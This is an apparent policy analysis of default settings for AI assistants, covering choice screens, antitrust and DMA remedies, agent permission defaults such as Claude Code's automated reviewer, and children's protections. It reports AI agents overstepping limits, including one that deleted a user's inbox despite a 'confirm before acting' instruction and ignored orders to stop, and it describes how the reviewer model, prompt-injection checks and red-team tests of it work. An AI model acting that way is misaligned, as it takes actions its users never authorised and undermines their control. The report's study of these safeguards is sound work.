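
A choice screen favours the name people already know. For search engines that is Google, but for assistants it may well be ChatGPT. ChatGPT became very popular even though neither Android nor the iPhone presets it as the main assistant. An assistant choice screen could therefore take more users from Gemini than a search choice screen takes from Google, while doing little for smaller companies.

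ChatGPT's success also shows that an assistant can do well without a preset. People can keep two assistants and use them for different tasks, which they seldom do with search engines. The preset may matter most for quick requests, where opening a separate app takes longer than pressing the side button.

Switching assistants may become harder with time, however. A search engine works almost as well for a new user as for a long-standing one, but an assistant is more useful once it has stored details about someone's family, work and habits. A choice screen shown after six months would therefore favour the preset assistant, even if the person would have preferred another at the start. A regulator that wanted to try a delayed choice screen should have it appear within weeks, or require companies to let people transfer those details to another assistant.

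People may also be slow to notice that a preset assistant is poor. Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, who then rated its quality lower. Bing's share fell by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of up to 9 points. Wrong answers from an assistant can be harder to spot than badly ordered links, so competition may put even less pressure on companies to improve a preset assistant.

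### Limits on default contracts in the United States

In 2024 a US federal court ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. The company was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies that also covered AI assistants, because these could become the next way people reach search.

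Srinivasan explains on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that the court restricted exclusive default contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google therefore cannot pay phone makers to keep rival assistants off their devices. It can still pay to have Gemini preset, and the judge declined to require choice screens. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year, which gives competitors a regular chance to bid. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

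Evidence from search suggests that the yearly limit could matter more than a choice screen would have. If another company won the contract for a popular phone, millions of people would try its assistant. But only a very rich company could outbid Google, and the phone maker would choose the winner partly on price rather than on what suits the phone's owner.

Srinivasan argues that the remedies do not go far enough because a side button or wake word selects an assistant before the user can compare any. Under this proposal, manufacturers could still ship a phone with a preset assistant, but they would have to let the owner quickly reassign the button to another one. This would help people who already know which assistant they want. It would do much less for everyone else if assistants resemble search engines, where the effort of switching was not what kept people with Google.

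### Opening Android to rival assistants in the EU

European regulators have focused on what a rival assistant can do once someone has chosen it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms, among other duties, to let other developers use the same operating system features as the platforms' own services. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out what Google must do to comply. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), other companies' assistants had only restricted access to important Android functions, while Gemini had full access.

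The measures cover 11 features, which PPC Land describes in four groups. A phone's owner will be able to activate a rival assistant by voice or with the home button. With permission, the assistant will be able to use information from apps, sensors and the screen to infer what the owner is doing. It will also be able to carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi or ordering food, and to use the phone's hardware and Google's on-device AI models.

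Google has until 1 August 2027 to provide most of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The measures are binding, but the procedure that produced them cannot lead to a fine, and Google can challenge them in court.

These rules allow Gemini to remain the preset assistant. They make rivals more useful to people who seek them out, which is necessary for competition, but Google could comply fully and still keep most of the users who never try another assistant. People may have more reason to seek out a rival assistant that can book a taxi than a rival search engine with slightly different results.

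A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027. Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on for new queries from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They call this part of their analysis speculative, but it suggests that the data will not greatly improve rival services.

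In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to the WhatsApp system that businesses use to message customers, after finding that Meta had in effect shut them out, according to PPC Land. WhatsApp users can again reach other assistants, but the order does not require Meta to add a way to turn off its own.

#### Google's and Apple's objections

Google says the measures will make phones less secure. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argues that phone makers already vet the assistants that get access to Android, and that the Commission's order would give outside apps powerful permissions without that vetting. He also objects that Google would have to share Europeans' searches without their knowledge or consent.

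According to MLex (2026), Rita Wezembeek, a director at the Commission, had called such security concerns a "non-argument" in June because the DMA lets companies take the steps needed to protect their systems. That is too dismissive, since an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious damage if its maker were careless or dishonest. But the final measures address much of this risk by letting Google require independent certification before an assistant gets the most sensitive functions, and by letting users refuse any assistant access to any feature. How much protection this provides will depend on the certification terms, which Google must publish in draft by February 2027.

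The objection about search data is harder to answer, because people whose searches Google shares will not have agreed to the sharing. The Commission relies on anonymisation instead of consent. Google must leave out account details, search histories, exact times and rare queries that could identify someone, and independent auditors will check the recipients. Asking every user would add little if the anonymisation works, but people will have lost their privacy through a default they never saw if it fails.

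In June 2026 Apple said it was delaying its new Siri AI service in Europe because the Commission had not given it enough guidance on complying with the DMA. The Commission denied that the law prevented the launch. Wezembeek said Apple had wanted a "regulatory holiday" during which it could launch Siri without opening the iPhone to competing assistants.

A temporary exemption would have brought the new Siri to Europeans sooner, but it would also have made Siri the first capable assistant that many of them used on their phones. Rivals would have arrived only after people had got used to it. The search experiments suggest that such a head start can last, and an assistant's memory could prolong it. The Commission therefore had good reason to insist on access for rivals from the start, although European iPhone owners have to wait for the new Siri while the dispute continues.

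## Setting the default permissions of agents

An assistant that can order a taxi or send an email needs a default for what it may do without asking. Most of the products that Kochar and colleagues audited let users require approval before an agent acts. Other possible defaults are for the agent to follow standing rules that the user set in advance, to have a second model review each action, or to act with no checks. A bad default can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can spend money, delete files or post in the user's name before anyone notices.

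### One trip under four defaults

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent books a flight. The agent picks a travel reservation tool, retrieves the user's name and date of birth from its memory, submits the payment details and makes the booking. This can go wrong without anyone intending harm. For example, a badly built reservation tool might request a passport number for a domestic flight, and the agent might supply it.

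If an agent booking a flight asks before every action, the user gets a prompt for the search, for each piece of personal data and for the payment. This default gives the user the most control in theory, but most of the prompts concern harmless steps, and answering them all may take as much effort as booking the flight without the agent.

Standing rules let the user decide once which kinds of action the agent may take, must ask about, or may never take. The rules only work if software outside the model enforces them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

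Under automated review, a second model compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that go beyond it. The user faces few interruptions but can't easily predict what the second model will allow. With no checks, the agent can act without approval, so nothing stops it from making a mistake such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. This setting is reasonable only where mistakes can do little harm, such as on an isolated test computer.

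The table assumes standing rules that let the agent search, make it ask before spending and keep it out of private data.

| Step | Ask every time | Standing rules | Automated review | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Prompt | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Pay for the flight the user requested | Prompt | Prompt | Runs | Runs |
| Add insurance that nobody requested | Prompt | Prompt | Stops, if the reviewer notices | Runs |
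| Read bank transactions to plan a budget | Prompt | Stops | Stops, if the reviewer notices | Runs |

Products often combine these arrangements, and not always openly. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to ensure that it asked before every action.

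ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no such permissions and opened Gmail without asking. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. These products change quickly, but the cases show that an auditor should test whether an "ask" setting actually prompts the user, whether the same rule applies in every mode, and whether the user can withdraw a permission.

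Academic designs do no better overall. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and checked whether each required little work from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them without depending on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though commercial agents generally allow this.

### Automated review becomes the default

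Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask before doing either. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. In October it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week. People who had pinned another mode kept it, while others who had chosen a different default might see a single prompt to switch.

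According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files skip the review, as do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.

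The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Another check scans web pages and files for prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

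#### The evidence for the change

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude asks them to approve, so they don't approve everything, although plans may need correcting more often than single commands.

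In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

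People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring human approval as well as automated review would have raised the number of commands stopped in this test from 937 to only 943, and people would have had to answer a prompt for every action.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, a loss of attention that consent banners also cause. Part of the decline could also reflect differences between testers, if those who hurried saw more prompts and read them less. But fatigue cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because even fresh testers let through about 83 per cent. Fewer prompts would not have brought them close to the reviewer's 89 per cent.

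Many of the testers may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that permission prompts show a command but not its effects. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting records from a working database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode.

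#### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this work, and it benefits when customers leave Claude working for hours. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Someone whose photographs or company database were at risk might read commands more carefully. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be subtle.

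The flagged sessions are not a random sample of all sessions, and they came only from accounts that had opted in to sharing their data. Auto mode was still optional, so its users may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they gave Claude. If the safety systems flagged many auto-mode sessions for attempts the reviewer had already blocked, the harmful share would look smaller without any session being safer. The shares also don't account for the number of sessions, and auto mode would lose this advantage if it led to about 2.6 times as many flagged sessions.

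The reviewer did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in its employees' sessions, and the version of the reviewer in use at the time missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary, harmless actions.

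Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer by attacking it with synthetic cases. After two weeks of repairs, the reviewer's miss rate on these cases had fallen from 12 to 7 per cent. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against the Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, however, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, with only 0.09 per cent succeeding even when there were no checks.

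The largest gap in the evidence is about the October change. Anthropic's published data are about Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers, but most Claude apps serve people who ask for help with email, documents and travel. A reviewer that recognises a destructive command may be worse at judging whether someone would want their sister copied on an email.

### When the advantage would disappear

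The new default could also change how often an agent tries something dangerous. People may hand over longer and riskier tasks when they don't have to approve each step, and nobody is watching to interrupt the agent. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead is the number attempted multiplied by the share the check misses.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions under manual approval. At the rates measured in the controlled test, people would let through 86.4 of them, while the reviewer would let through 11. The reviewer would let through 86.4 if the agent attempted about 785 (86.4 / 0.11), so the new default loses its advantage if it leads to about eight times as many dangerous attempts. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

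| People let through | Reviewer lets through | Increase in attempts that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 86.4% (all testers) | 11% | 7.9 times |
| 83% (early in a session) | 11% | 7.5 times |
| 95% (after 50 prompts) | 11% | 8.6 times |
| 86.4% (all testers) | 17% (earlier version, real mistakes) | 5.1 times |
| 10% (an imagined very careful user) | 11% | No advantage to begin with |

An eightfold increase in dangerous attempts seems unlikely for someone who uses the agent much as before. Anthropic reports that programmers at businesses using auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, the reviewer would still let through far fewer than people do. The increase could be larger for someone who starts leaving several agents running overnight.

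The calculation treats all dangerous actions as equally bad, but an unattended agent could do more damage before anyone steps in. The increase needed to cancel the advantage may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, so a provider should make it easy to go back to manual approval and should not nag people who do.

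### What happens when people write their own rules

Standing rules seem like a solution, since the user makes a few decisions calmly and the software applies them. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included managing an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

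One group of participants approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance into those that would run and those it referred to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Automated review, then asked | Own rules |
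|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked every time (95 per cent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the automated-review group, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

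The rules had little effect because 81 per cent of them were set to "ask", so participants still had to decide when the agent was about to act. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

Before the task, participants answered questions about similar situations, and 17 of the 35 later approved at least one action they had said the assistant should never take. Yet this group felt about as much in control as the others did. A provider therefore cannot cite a survey of how in control users feel as evidence that a permission system protects them.

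It isn't clear why people approved more after writing rules. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out anything objectionable. The categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, so "ask" was often a sensible answer. But this does not explain the rules on private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though none of the assistant's tasks required such access.

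The study was small, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. The result was much the same in the original random sample, though that sample included only 16 people with their own rules.

#### Reconciling the two studies

People who approved each action in Yan's study refused about 60 per cent of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The study's 18 prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. In Claude Code, a dangerous command may be one among hundreds, and it is written in code. Human approval can therefore be useful if the questions are few and clear. If people let through 40 per cent of dangerous actions and an automated reviewer lets through 17 per cent, the reviewer loses its advantage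 when it faces only 2.4 times as many dangerous attempts. The case for automated review is weaker in consumer apps than it appears from Anthropic's headline figures.

The automated reviewer in Yan's study flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the tasks required. It lost its advantage when it asked people whether to allow the flagged actions, because they approved 46 per cent of the overreach. Blocking all ten would have prevented the overreach, but the assistant would have needed another way to complete three legitimate steps. Seven actions are too few to establish how accurate such a reviewer is, but the results do show that the response to a warning matters as much as the warning itself.

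#### Predicting the answers

Wu and colleagues propose software that learns people's rules for sharing data. They asked 205 people which data they would share with an assistant in various situations, and trained a system to predict the answers from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, or 94.4 per cent when only high-confidence predictions were counted. With no record of a person's choices, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

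This is a personalised default, and its usual drawback is that it needs data about the user. At 85 per cent accuracy, the system also has only about a 20 per cent chance of getting every decision right when booking a trip, if the booking involves ten separate decisions about data and the errors are independent. It could be useful for suggesting rules that the user then confirms, but it is not accurate enough to hand over a passport number unsupervised.

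### How people's use of prompts changes

Users who start with frequent permission prompts often reduce them later. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from data Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share grew with experience. At the time, the product still asked about each action by default. Part of the rise may reflect users setting up the product to suit them, according to Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

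Growing trust is one explanation for why experienced users stopped approving each of the agent's steps. They also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which suggests that some were watching for problems instead. Others were probably just tired of approving every step.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

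Respondents were describing their own behaviour, and how testers behaved in Anthropic's experiment suggests that careful reading is rarer than people believe. But the answers also show that attention is selective. About three quarters of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access. Prompting only for risky actions would make better use of this attention than prompting for everything.

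Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button treats it as one. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had clicked that button for system commands or had used the mode with no checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Asking every time is a "slippery" default in Willis's sense, because each prompt gives people another reason to opt out. A comparison of defaults should include the settings people end up using. If constant prompts lead people to run a quarter of sessions without checks, a reviewer that misses 11 or even 17 per cent of dangerous actions looks much better.

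### Defaults that need no attention

Some protections work even if the user never reads a prompt and the reviewer makes a mistake. They limit what an agent can reach, how much it can spend, or how permanent its actions are. In Yan's results, the 34 people who answered a prompt for every action approved 96 actions they had not requested. To estimate roughly what these protections could achieve, the table matches each kind of unrequested action with a protection that could have prevented or reversed it.

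| Unrequested action | Approvals | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the airport to confirm the flight | 30 | None needed, since it does little harm |
| Reading bank transactions or private messages | 24 | No access by default |
| Buying travel insurance or a lounge pass | 23 | A budget that covers only the requested purchases |
| Permanently deleting an old timesheet | 12 | A bin from which the user can recover files |
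| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 7 | No access to social media by default |

Limits on data, spending and deletion would have covered 59 of the 66 approvals that were not for phone calls. This is a best case because it assumes that each limit fits the task perfectly.

#### Limits on access

The safest default gives an agent access only to what the current task needs and withdraws that access when the task ends, because an agent cannot leak documents it has no access to. Many people want such limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 59 per cent said the same of email or other personal information.

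Default permissions are hard to set because nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will require. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, often block legitimate work. The product then offers to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the protection off. Even a well-chosen sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it from the agent.

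Software also has to recognise which actions a limit covers. Yan built a tool that sorts agents' functions into categories such as spending and deleting. A "never" rule based on the tool missed 14 per cent of the functions it should have stopped. Where possible, a limit should therefore apply to the account or file itself. Disconnecting the agent from a bank account, for example, works however the agent describes its actions.

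#### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the user's loss, but an agent can still buy things the user didn't want. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a $300 flight and a $40 ride and gives it $400. The remaining $60 would cover both the $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass from Yan's study. A $350 cap would leave only $10, too little for either, but a fare increase of more than $10 would then stop the whole booking.

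A sensible default is to give the agent a separate spending limit for each task, slightly above the expected price, and have it ask the user if it needs more. These requests would be rare and include a concrete reason, so the user would be more likely to read them. The card or payment service should enforce the limit, since an agent that misreads its instructions might also misread its limit.

Payment companies cannot yet do much more than limit what an agent spends. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a discussion at a banking conference about how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. A bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. For example, it can refuse a payment above $400, but it cannot tell that the customer wanted a flight and not a lounge pass.

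#### Undo

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or exposing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In one, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, for which "~" is shorthand. Where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent of cases involved permanent loss, 31 per cent were easy to fix and 29 per cent took substantial work to fix. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so the 40 per cent figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent.

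The approval process was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, a prompt had not given enough information to judge the action, with some reports involving both. Failures in the products' safeguards were a factor in 218 reports, so most of the problem cannot be attributed to inattentive users.

YoloFS, a research file system, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can check what each command did and reverse it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted users less.

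Letting users undo an agent's changes replaces many small decisions made in advance with one made afterwards, when the user can see the result. This still requires some attention, but a mistake does less harm. In the reports where the timing was known, 83 per cent of users noticed the harm at once and 10 per cent only later. Because some users notice late, a product should keep old versions for weeks, not just until the session ends.

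Undo cannot recall a leaked password or a message that someone has read. A delay can help with some of these actions, and Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Holding an email for 30 seconds gives a user who is watching time to stop it, but it won't help someone who has walked away.

The best starting point for a consumer assistant is probably an agent with access only to what the task needs, a budget for each task, and deletions that can be undone. Automated review would handle routine actions, and the product would ask the user only about actions that are both consequential and hard to reverse, stating the amount or the recipient in plain language. Nobody has tested this full combination on ordinary consumers. A provider could do so in a randomised test that includes harmless overreach, like the actions in Yan's study.

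### What regulators have said

Regulators have begun to publish expectations for agents, but there seems to be no general rule on whether an agent must ask before it acts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone furthest. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these agents may need FCA authorisation, at launch or as they gain new abilities.

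This matters for defaults because an update that lets an assistant make payments could turn an unregulated product into a regulated one. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and that it has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

Spain's data protection authority advises users to give agents "keys, not blank cheques", according to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026). This is good advice, but it relies on each user to limit an agent's permissions when a default could do so for everyone. Users can also follow it only if the product lets them grant permissions that narrow.

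In the United States, the emphasis is on liability. In *A view from DC*, an opinion column from October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the Federal Trade Commission's position is that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do. Such liability gives companies a reason to choose safe defaults but doesn't specify what those defaults should be.

Companies may be tempted to keep asking users for approval, because if a user clicked "approve" before an agent emptied an account, the company could argue that the user had authorised the payment. Regulators and courts should be slow to accept that argument. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a click is poor evidence that someone understood what an agent was about to do. Approval would be better evidence if the prompt stated the consequence plainly, appeared rarely,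 and had led a fair share of test users to refuse when they should.

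## Setting defaults for children and teenagers

Regulators have left most defaults for agents to the companies that build them, but they regulate defaults for children much more closely. From July 2027, a California law will require many chatbots to give children protective settings that only a parent can change. European and British rules already describe what the default settings on young people's accounts should be.

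The usual argument for letting people choose is weaker for children. A 13-year-old may not foresee the consequences of confiding in a chatbot for months, and the law already limits what children can agree to. Where a company relies on consent under the GDPR, children need a parent's approval if they are below an age that each EU country sets between 13 and 16. The possible harm is also much more serious than an unwanted email summary. California's law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that the law passed the state's two chambers by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4.

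A default that only a parent can change is also less "slippery", in Willis's sense, because the company can't get the child to opt out by asking repeatedly. The company can still try to persuade the parent to change it.

Setting separate defaults for children is difficult because the company has to know which users are children. It can ask people their age, estimate it from their behaviour or face, or check a document. It can also avoid this problem by giving everyone the protections meant for children.

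### Automatic protections and parental controls

Instagram turns on some protections for teenagers by default and leaves others for parents to set up. It puts anyone under 18 who signs up into a restricted "teen account", which is private by default, and PBS reports that leaving it requires a parent's permission. Since October 2025, these accounts have also filtered content to roughly the standard of a film rated for ages 13 and over. Supervision, which lets parents manage settings and see which topics interest their child, starts only after a parent finds the tool and sends an invitation.

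Meta said in April 2025 that 97 per cent of 13-to-15-year-olds had stayed in the restricted accounts, but it has disclosed less about supervision. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) reports that the number of supervised American teenagers more than doubled in a year but doesn't give the number or the share. Social Media Today relays the best available figure, which unnamed insiders gave to the Washington Post. The Hill carries an NBC News report on Snapchat and Discord, and Pew Research Center (2016) asked American parents about tools of any kind.

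| Protection | How it starts | Uptake | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram teen accounts, ages 13 to 15 | Automatically | 97% stayed | Meta |
| Instagram supervision | A parent sets it up | Under 10% of teenagers, end of 2022 | Unnamed insiders |
| Snapchat's family centre | A parent sets it up | Under 1% of users under 18 | NBC News |
| Any tool to block, filter or monitor | A parent sets it up | 39% of parents | Parents, in a Pew survey |

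Teenagers under 16 already needed a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, so the 97 per cent figure is not evidence that they like them. The figure also leaves out everyone who gave a false age. If a quarter of 13-to-15-year-olds had adult accounts, the share protected would be about 73 per cent, still many times the share under supervision. Even if supervision covered 10 per cent of teenagers before it doubled, about four in five would still be unsupervised.

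In Pew's survey, 48 per cent of parents had looked through their teenager's call records or messages, more than had used any technical control, so low uptake doesn't mean that parents are indifferent. They may find it easier to check a teenager's phone than to learn a separate control panel for each app.

High uptake does little to protect teenagers if the safety features don't work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by child safety campaigners, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and judged only eight fully effective. In a survey by the parents' group ParentsTogether, nearly 60 per cent of the children who had received unwanted messages on Instagram believed that adults had sent some of them. Meta told Time that the survey was based on a misunderstanding of its tools.

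According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), a test that Meta commissioned from the safety company Alice found 68 per cent less mature content on default teen accounts than in a leading competitor's version for teenagers. Alice used Meta's definition of mature content and compared two companies. Measuring the effect of the default would require comparing teen and adult accounts on Instagram.

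### How four chatbots treat teenagers

#### ChatGPT

When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, teenagers got extra content protections once their account was linked to a parent's, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teen mode if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stricter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex, along with break reminders. In this mode, the chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

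The change probably protects many more teenagers. If one family in ten had linked accounts, an age estimator that missed half of all teenagers would still reach five times as many as account linking. But Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the number of linked accounts is unknown.

Some important features still require parents and teenagers to link their accounts, which both must agree to do. Parents then receive alerts about self-harm or eating disorders and can set quiet hours, but they can't read the chats. In the 2025 version, they could also turn off memory and model training for the teenager. Those settings were therefore opt-outs, and few families could have used them if linking was as rare as supervision on Instagram.

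The fullest outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The group, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but no alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's.

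If alerts had worked on even 22 per cent of such accounts, the chance of getting none across 12 accounts would have been only about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes the accounts are independent, and new accounts may behave differently from older ones. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how often alerts fire and how long they take to arrive. Until then, parents who have linked accounts can't safely assume that all is well because they haven't received an alert.

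In the test, the teen version had also largely dropped the follow-up questions that keep people talking, but it kept other invitations to stay in the chat, even during a crisis. Content filters and a chatbot's conversational habits are separate defaults, so an auditor needs to test both.

#### Meta AI, Gemini and Character.AI

Common Sense Media rated Meta AI "unacceptable" for teenagers in August 2025. Meta later extended Instagram's 13+ standard to its AI chats, according to Particle.news' *Instagram Sets PG-13 Default for Teen Accounts*. In January 2026, Meta also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, but still let them use the main assistant.

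Gemini's setting that saves chats and lets Google use them for training is on by default for adults and off for under-18s, who can turn it on. Google also applies stricter content rules to teenagers. In 2025 it began opening Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Access is on unless a parent turns it off, which is a weak arrangement for the youngest users because it relies on parents to act. Common Sense Media rated both the teen and under-13 versions "high risk" in September 2025.

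In November 2025, after lawsuits from bereaved families, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with invented characters, instead of setting a comparable default. This removes the need to tune dozens of settings but makes age checks more important, since a teenager who passes as an adult gets the adult product. These three companies may have changed their settings since, so an auditor should test new accounts registered with a teenager's date of birth.

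### What the law requires

Britain's children's code has applied since September 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Its seventh standard requires "high privacy" settings by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different setting, taking account of the child's best interests. Location tracking and profiling should also normally be off by default. Companies should preserve a child's choices, or the high-privacy defaults, when they update their software. The code is statutory guidance, so the Information Commissioner's Office considers it when enforcing data protection law but cannot fine a company for breaching the code alone.

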